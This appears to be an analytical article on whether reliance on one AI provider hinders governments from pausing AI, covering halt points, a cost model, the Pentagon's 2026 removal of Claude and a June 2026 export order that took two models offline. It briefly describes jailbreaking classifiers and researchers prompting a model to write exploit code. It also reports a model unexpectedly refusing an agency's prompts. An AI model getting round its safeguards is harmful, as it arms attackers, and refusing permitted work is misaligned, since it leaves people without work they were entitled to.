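# Dependence on a single AI provider and governments' ability to pause AI

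## What pausing AI involves and how dependence could obstruct it

A pause on artificial intelligence is a temporary halt to developing or using AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Only a handful of companies make these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are model providers, which develop models and supply access to them, either directly or through a cloud company.

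Government agencies use frontier models for some of their own work, and they oversee banks, hospitals and airlines that do the same. A single-provider dependence exists when important work cannot continue at an acceptable level without one company's models. Such a dependence could make it hard for a government to order a halt in an emergency, even if it had full legal power to do so. No government has yet halted, for safety reasons, an AI system that its own work relied on, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

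### How an agency reaches a model, and where a halt can act

An AI assistant used by a government official depends on a chain of suppliers. A cloud company houses specialized computer chips in data centers and rents out time on them. The AI provider trains a model on such chips and then runs copies of it to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Often, a contractor's software passes the agency's data to the model and puts the replies to use. In the forum essay *AI in Government*, prue (2025) names Palantir and Anduril as such contractors and warns that their position across many agencies creates another dependence in addition to the one on the model.

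Amazon's government cloud is one such route. FedScoop reported that Amazon has federal authorization to offer Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama for high-sensitivity government work. OpenAI's models received the same clearances in June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An agency can therefore use models from rival providers while all its requests run through one cloud company. For most states other than the United States and China, the chain also crosses a border, because they reach frontier models through programming interfaces and cloud services (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

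Nobody controls the whole AI supply chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. A halt therefore has to act at a particular point in the chain, and that point determines what it stops. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, lists six such points for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software tools with little supervision. Most of the six also apply to a plain chatbot.

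| Where the halt acts | What it stops | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Use of a particular tool | The agent's program, by another route | Organization using the system |
| Server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | A copy started elsewhere; the model, for everyone else | Organization using the system, or cloud company |
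| Servers running the model | Replies to requests | The program, with tool requests already sent | Provider |
| Chips | Access to processors | Chips already sold, since export controls govern only their purchase | Chip maker or regulator |
| Electricity | The local equipment | Effects already produced elsewhere | Utility or data center |

The last column matters most for a government. As Perez observes, public regulators cannot act at these places themselves and have to get a company to do it. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models worked this way. It barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

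Most of the table does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, concludes from earlier work that rules aimed only at the big cloud companies would leave such copies ungoverned.

### Halting use and halting training

"Pausing AI" can mean an order to halt training, which stops the development of new models but leaves existing ones running, or an order to halt use, which stops people from running a model already in service. The AI rules now in force lean toward the first. The computing thresholds that Ansari reviews, such as the European Union's line at 10^25 operations, all count the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it.

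Training is also easier to stop than the use of finished models. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, which are hard to hide, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

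If a government halts only training, its agencies keep the models they have, so a tax office that relies on one can operate as usual. Barnett proposes this kind of regime, partly because continued access to existing models would make a halt less materially damaging and less politically difficult. Dependence would then obstruct a halt on training only indirectly, through the companies and investors who have staked money on further progress.

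But a pause may have to halt both training and use. If the dangerous model already exists, stopping the next training run does nothing about it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes this point by distinguishing the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, the further adjustment of a finished model. A halt on training also requires a way to check that a data center is only running models, not training them. Where rival states distrust the available checks, Barnett notes, the last resort is to power off the chips and let inspectors confirm it, which ends use along with training. A dependent government would find it harder to halt use than to halt training.

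A halt of either kind requires someone with the legal authority to order it, someone, possibly someone else, with the technical ability to carry it out, and a government willing to accept the consequences. Perez offers some evidence on the first two, from 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm that two language models coded independently. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and in 506 of those legal authority was missing. For physical harms and for agents, what was missing was more often the technical means.

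As Perez acknowledges, those figures depend heavily on the choice to code deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law, although reliable screening for them does not exist either. The figures also provide almost no evidence about the third requirement, because a government loses nothing it needs when a deepfake is taken down.

The literature on willingness to pause offers more argument than data. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes the same gap between formal authority and practical control in a single worker, who may remain formally "in the loop" while the practical capacity to supervise, or to recover from a failure, changes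 over time. Neither work treats this as inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki think that retained expertise and tested fallbacks can prevent it, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* argues for "governable dependence", in which people keep the particular skills their role still requires and delegate the rest.

### The argument, link by link

The argument that dependence obstructs a pause is a chain of five claims, some much better supported than others.

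The argument that dependence could obstruct a pause begins with governments' growing reliance on a single AI provider, which is best treated as an assumption. Security clearances like Amazon's show that governments can use a provider's services, but not how much government work relies on them or how much of that work would stop if access ended.

Skills and alternatives then decay. The best evidence comes from experiments by Liu and colleagues, reported in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the experimenters removed without warning. Those participants went on to solve 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had an assistant, and they gave up more often. That gap is large for such a brief exposure, but it concerns individuals doing school arithmetic. A department might recover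 faster if it has manuals, supervisors and retired staff it can call back, or much more slowly if it has dismissed the people who knew the work.

Several theoretical papers argue for the more pessimistic view. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, because the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge have gone. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that the loss can go unnoticed in normal times because output holds up, and managers discover it only when something breaks. Delegation may also reinforce itself. According to *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), people who delegate a task practice it less, so if the skill fades with disuse, they become slower or worse at doing the task unaided and find delegating the next one more attractive.

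*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loop with two equations. Human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows with practice on the tasks people still do themselves and declines in proportion to the share they delegate to AI. That share grows whenever the AI's capability exceeds human skill, and it grows faster when others are delegating too. In this model, a society with full skill and no delegation is stable as long as the AI's capability stays below 1, the level of a fully skilled person. Above 1, that state is unstable, and any small amount of delegation grows. The model is built on the assumption that delegation erodes skill, so its results show what follows from that assumption but are not evidence for it.

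Alternatives on the market can also weaken. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes how software built around one model's quirks becomes costly to move to another, especially when the provider also supplies the surrounding tools.

The third claim is that all this makes stopping more damaging. Barnett expects the visible losses from restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that once AI is part of power grids, communications and the financial system, shutting it down may be impossible without disrupting civilization itself. They offer this as a scenario and do not estimate the losses. It seems hard to dispute that the losses would grow with dependence, but their size is unknown and depends on how fast each service could recover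 by other means.

Fourth, dependence gives the provider more bargaining power and an advantage in knowledge. A customer that cannot switch providers has little leverage, but the evidence that this matters is thin. Barnett documents AI companies lobbying against regulation, which they could do just as well if every agency had three suppliers. Perez makes a stronger case for the knowledge advantage by comparing AI with aviation. Airlines do not build their aircraft, but they monitor their own flight data and employ engineers who understand the aircraft, and independent investigators provide a further check. Organizations that use AI models cannot inspect them, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate them. Both therefore rely on the provider's account of whether a model is dangerous when the decision to halt it depends on that information.

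Finally, the government delays, grants exceptions or does not act. This is a prediction about political behavior and does not necessarily follow from the other four, because governments sometimes accept very large losses in an emergency.

Concentration could also make a pause easier, because a few large providers and cloud companies are easier to find, monitor and order to stop than many small ones. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes cloud companies as a convenient point of regulation, and Barnett calls the concentrated supply of chips an asset that governments should preserve.

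The two claims can both be true, since one concerns how easily an order takes effect and the other what the order costs.

### What a halt costs

A simple model helps to show when dependence would matter. Take each function that relies on the halted model, and let L be the loss for each day the function goes without it. Let s be the substitution time, the number of days it takes to restore the function by other means. A halt that lasts t days then costs

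total cost = sum over all functions of L × min(t, s)

The "min" is there because losses end when the halt ends or the substitute is ready, whichever comes first. The government acts if the harm it expects to avoid exceeds this total.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three government functions run on one provider's model. Without it, the first two lose $6 million a day each and the third loses $1 million a day. Restoring them without any frontier model takes 30, 90 and 2 days respectively. In a 14-day halt, the first two are down throughout and lose $84 million each, while the third is down for two days and loses $2 million, for a total of $170 million.

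The government could prepare by keeping a contract with a second vendor whose model can take over all three functions within a day. Alternatively, it could maintain an AI-independent fallback, a tested way of doing the work without a frontier model, which restores the first two functions in three days. The table also gives the result for a longer halt of 90 days.

| Preparation | What the government halts | 14-day halt | 90-day halt |
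|---|---|---|---|
| None | One provider, or all frontier models | $170m | $722m |
| Second vendor | One provider | $13m | $13m |
| Second vendor | All frontier models | $170m | $722m |
| AI-independent fallback | One provider, or all frontier models | $38m | $38m |

The second vendor protects somewhat better than the fallback when the problem is limited to one company, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. If the danger is common to all frontier models, the fallback is far better, because the order to pause also stops the second vendor's model. Officials who order a halt will rarely know how long it must last. Without preparation, each further day costs them $12 million until day 30 and $6 million after that until day 90. With the fallback, the total cost stops rising after day three.

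The difference can decide whether a government orders a halt. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and a 14-day halt would certainly prevent it. An unprepared government that compares costs would order the halt only if it put the chance of the accident above 17 percent. With the fallback, the threshold is 3.8 percent. But the provider knows more about the danger than officials do, and if it persuades them that the chance is 2 percent, they will not order the halt in either case.

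The formula also implies that fading skills raise the cost of a halt only in some cases. If the first function's substitution time doubles from 30 days to 60, a 14-day halt costs the same, because the function would be down for all 14 days either way. If the third function's substitution time rises from 2 days to 14, the cost rises by $12 million. Fading skills therefore matter for long halts and for work that people can still take over quickly.

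A real halt would be more complicated than the model, which treats functions as separate. A failure in one service can spread to others, and several functions may depend on the same few experts as substitutes. Daily losses may also rise as backlogs grow. Assuming that a second vendor would be ready within a day is optimistic too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies with several cloud vendors have trouble making the systems work together.

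Two vendors may also share a point of failure. AWS advertises access to several families of models through a single interface as a way to reduce vendor risk. This makes it easier to swap one model for another, but an order or outage that stops the cloud service stops access to all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that, in general, a fallback has to be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. From the 1960s to the 1980s, prue recounts, the Pentagon required that at least two separate plants be able to make each critical component of military electronics. This provided an independent fallback if a factory was lost, but it would not have helped if the component itself had turned out to be dangerous.

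The formula leaves out the cost of preparing for a halt. A second contract costs money every year. A fallback without AI means paying people to keep doing some work by hand that a model could do faster, and an agency bears that expense even in years when no halt occurs.

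## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, removed Anthropic's Claude, which had been the main AI model on its classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the order on February 27, and officials confirmed in early October that use had ended. The department was changing vendors after a dispute over contract terms, and rival companies' models stayed available throughout. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how an emergency halt would go, but it shows in unusual detail how long replacing a model can take.

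### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the ban. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work.

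Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later called this a mistake. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been badly placed if that model had fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

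Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform for the military. In October, a Korean and a Taiwanese news outlet carried a BBC account of that work. The Korean article, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), described Claude as a tool for sorting and analyzing information on Maven. The Taiwanese article, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), added that Claude organized satellite images and drone footage and helped identify possible military targets.

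Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, gave Scientific American a more modest description. She said Claude worked much like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Both descriptions can be true, because a summary of drone footage can influence a strike that a person then orders. If Kahn's account is right, though, the Pentagon was removing a fairly simple kind of AI. An agent that carried out many steps of a job itself would probably be harder to replace.

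Anthropic handed each of these copies of Claude to the department or to a prime contractor and did not run them itself. After the handover, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government never rebutted the company's evidence of this. The Pentagon and its contractors could therefore have switched Claude off without Anthropic's help, which is not true of most AI services.

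### The quarrel over a vendor's limits

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In fall 2025 the department asked the company to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth required similar language in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

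Pentagon officials held that once the military buys a tool, it decides how to use it under its own standards and procedures. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that the department considered it unworkable to argue each case with a private company, because what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon involves many gray areas. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He concluded that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The complaint has some force when only one model runs on the classified networks, because a limit in that vendor's contract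 then limits everything the military can do there with a frontier model.

Anthropic based its argument on what Claude could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the military and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Before the ban he also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. But he considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company was concerned that existing law was written without AI in mind. The Pentagon can already collect Americans' social media posts and gun permits, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explained, and AI would let it do far more with such data. Anthropic also pointed out that it had no technical means of enforcing its limits, and it offered to help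 the department move to another vendor. That offer weakens the charge that Anthropic held a veto, because a customer who can leave does not have to accept the vendor's terms, although the Pentagon could not leave quickly.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without limits, which would treat Claude as essential rather than as a risk.

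Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and in the same post required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

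### From the order to the last system

Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of the order. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks. Treasury staff had lost access to the models by the end of that week.

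Some agencies learned what depended on Claude only as they removed it. On March 2 the health department, which was disabling its Claude service, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. These examples, from the government's own records in the District Court case, are good evidence that an agency can cut its staff off from an online chatbot very fast. They are much weaker evidence that this does little harm to its work, because the court was judging whether the orders were lawful and had no reason to measure that harm.

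The Defense Department moved more slowly, although it told Anthropic that the designation was "effective immediately", according to a statement quoted in Fortune (2026). On March 6 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave all units 180 days to remove the company's products. She told them to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had complied.

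Davies also allowed exemptions. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that a unit could apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists" if it submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Critical systems were first in line to have Claude removed, but they were also the only ones that could qualify to keep it. This policy is reasonable for an ordinary change of vendor, but in a halt for safety reasons it would leave a dangerous model running where a failure could do the most harm.

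A six-month deadline counted from Hegseth's post would have fallen on August 27, and the March memo's 180-day deadline on September 2. A second memo from Davies restarted the 180-day count on April 2, which moved the deadline to September 29. These dates come from *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) by Breaking Defense, which obtained the later memos.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the ban | What it required |
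|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | 0 | Removal within six months |
| March 6 | First memo from Davies | 7 | Removal by September 2 |
| April 2 | Second memo from Davies | 34 | Removal by September 29 |
| May 21 | Air Force order | 83 | Air Force to carry out the Pentagon's directive |
| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory notice | 132 | Contractors to report uses by August 1 and remove them by September 1 |

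Davies's second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week before the second memo, a federal judge had temporarily blocked Hegseth's order and one of his designations but left the Pentagon free to change vendors lawfully. The Pentagon probably reissued the memo to fit that ruling. If so, the last 27 days of the extension resulted from the litigation, not from the difficulty of replacing Claude.

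Paperwork also contributed to the delay. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue an order of less than one page. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors seven weeks later, although some seem to have heard earlier. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from the July notice had 54 days to comply, out of the six months Hegseth had originally allowed.

The department kept working to remove Claude during this time. It reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the remaining classified work would move by the end of the month.

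In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for military operations against Iran, as 吳 reported. If both they and Michael were right, the Iran work must have used Claude outside Maven. Otherwise, the move on Maven was less complete than he suggested. Either way, the last uses ended about 220 days after the order, more than five weeks past the first deadline and a few days past the final one.

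While most of the Defense Department was removing Claude, one part of it was adopting a newer Anthropic model. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would make the model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports from around mid-April that the District Court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were beginning to deploy it. The White House budget office was also preparing rules to let agencies use it. This may mean that agencies will return to a banned supplier when it has something they cannot get elsewhere. The court concluded instead that the government did not really regard Anthropic as an intolerable risk.

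### What took seven months

Installing a different model was the quick part of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that models are simple to swap, and the magazine said a swap on a classified network takes minutes.

Approval took far longer. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. But 101 days after the ban, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for those networks, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). New models must pass strict security reviews before they reach a classified system, and Kahn noted that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Some of the testing may have compared the models' abilities, a step that an emergency replacement could skip. Even so, approval and testing look like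 the largest single cause of delay for the classified networks.

The systems that staff had connected to Claude then had to be rebuilt. Engineers had to disconnect each integration separately, and a former defense official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing them would be painful. Users also had to learn new habits. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who have used one for months know which answers to check. Kahn worried that during the changeover users would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Rushing the replacement in an emergency would increase that risk.

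Michael described the result more favorably, saying that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He was defending his own department's decision, so his account needs independent support. Still, it is plausible that users adapted quickly to a replacement that was about as capable.

The problem for contractors was finding where they used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application it uses sends requests to an Anthropic model. Breaking Defense noted that even making an accurate inventory could be complex. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chain, and he expected many requests for waivers.

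Firms that knew where they used Claude could start replacing it sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that an investor in ten defense start-ups told CNBC all ten were replacing Claude within days of the ban. Trade associations told the District Court that contracts had been canceled, work had been disrupted, and companies had been forced to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

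The difficulty of finding Claude matters for a halt because officials would learn which applications depended on the model only when those applications failed. A customer removing a model needs a list of every place it runs, but a provider can shut down its own servers without one. Every application that calls the model would then stop working at once, including those nobody had listed, so the shutdown would be more complete than a customer's removal.

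The cost estimates that emerged in court are for Anthropic's losses. The company expected the full set of restrictions to cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government would have to pay for security testing, new software connections and retraining, and its contractors would have their own costs. There are no figures for these, so the case can show how long a replacement takes but not how much it costs the state.

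### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. The San Francisco case covered the designation under a procurement law for military information systems, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain security law, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

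Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on August 27, largely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation unlawful because the statute concerns an adversary who might secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI vendors.

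The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. By two votes to one, the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. They also rejected the claim of retaliation and gave considerable weight to the government's judgment in wartime. The court had refused to suspend the designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. In that decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

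The sharpest disagreement was over how a vendor might interfere with a military model. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin was unconvinced, because other software vendors could do the same and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it.

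Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, raised a broader worry about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he had stressed that the model might behave unpredictably, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

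A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. Lawfare described the government's fear of undisclosed guardrails of this kind. In a small precedent from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped it fix the problem. The incident is a reason to test a model on the actual work before relying on it, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer. Any vendor's model could refuse a task unexpectedly.

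On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban.

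Neither decision would necessarily prevent an emergency halt. Lin objected that officials had shown no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, but she accepted that the Constitution may allow the government to act first in a real emergency. The D.C. Circuit would probably defer to the government even more. A government that halts a model for safety reasons will have a stronger legal case if it can document the danger and has not publicly attacked the provider just beforehand.

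### What the seven months measure

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude and kept it running until the new models were ready, so it mostly avoided the daily losses (L in the cost formula). The case therefore provides an estimate of the substitution time (s) but almost no information about L.

Even the estimate of s needs adjusting, in both directions. Nobody was in much of a hurry. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months before the March instructions to look for Claude in contractors' systems, and organizations tend to use the time they have. A department that feared an imminent disaster could write a one-page order in an afternoon and put far more people on security testing. But the Pentagon was replacing Claude with similar products. A halt on all frontier models would make those unavailable too, and analysts would have to go through the drone footage with older tools or by eye.

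The case also shows that a second vendor is worth much less without advance approval. In the invented example of three government functions, the second vendor saved so much only because it could take over within a day. The Pentagon was still testing replacements after 101 days. If the second vendor in the example had needed that long, it would have saved nothing, because staff would already have restored all three functions without AI. The Pentagon is better prepared now, because ChatGPT and Grok already run on Maven. If it fell out with the vendor of one, it could presumably shift the work to the other much faster than it replaced Claude.

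Disconnecting a model is different from replacing it. Civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours. The Pentagon and its contractors controlled the servers on the classified networks, so there was probably no technical obstacle to switching Claude off there on the evening of February 27. Officials chose to keep it running, even though they had just declared its maker a threat to national security.

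Dependence is one explanation for that choice. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Davies allowed exemptions where no alternative existed, and Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake. But officials may also have seen no urgent danger. Lin pointed out that Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Even the D.C. Circuit saw the risk as one that Claude might fail the military at some later moment, which is compatible with a gradual phase-out. Both explanations are probably partly right. The case is fair evidence that dependence slows the removal of a model, but much weaker evidence that dependence would stop a government from disconnecting a model that officials believed was about to cause serious harm.

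Michael concluded that the Pentagon needs several models. Having several would not help in a halt on all frontier models, and the department's reliance on them as a group may be growing. One official told Vincent that subordinates can no longer bring work to the official's office without running it through AI at least once.

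## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from every customer in the world. This took about nine hours, whereas the Pentagon's removal of Claude, still under way at the time, took seven months. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later.

The episode is the best evidence so far that having few providers makes a halt easier. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because one of the two models had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running.

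### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. It said at the launch that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the version for the general public, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to involve hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in under 5 percent of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

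Anthropic was cautious because models of this class can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 12 partners in April and then to about 40 more US software companies. Further additions caused friction with the administration. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

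Anthropic expected people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said at the launch that ruling them out completely was probably impossible.

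### Nine hours on June 12

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, AWS. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a June 11 call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

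At 1 p.m. Eastern the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials told Axios that they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The deadline passed with both models still online. Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the written order set the 90-minute deadline, but that order did not arrive until 5:21 p.m.

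The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and it covered a Canadian engineer in Toronto as well as one working in Seattle on a visa.

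The letter did not bar American citizens from using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone. If it had kept verified records of its users' citizenship, as banks do, it could have kept serving Americans. The halt was therefore complete partly by accident, although officials presumably did not mind, since they had asked for a full withdrawal that afternoon.

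The cloud companies acted at Anthropic's request. At 9:26 p.m. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). The models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

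### Was the danger real?

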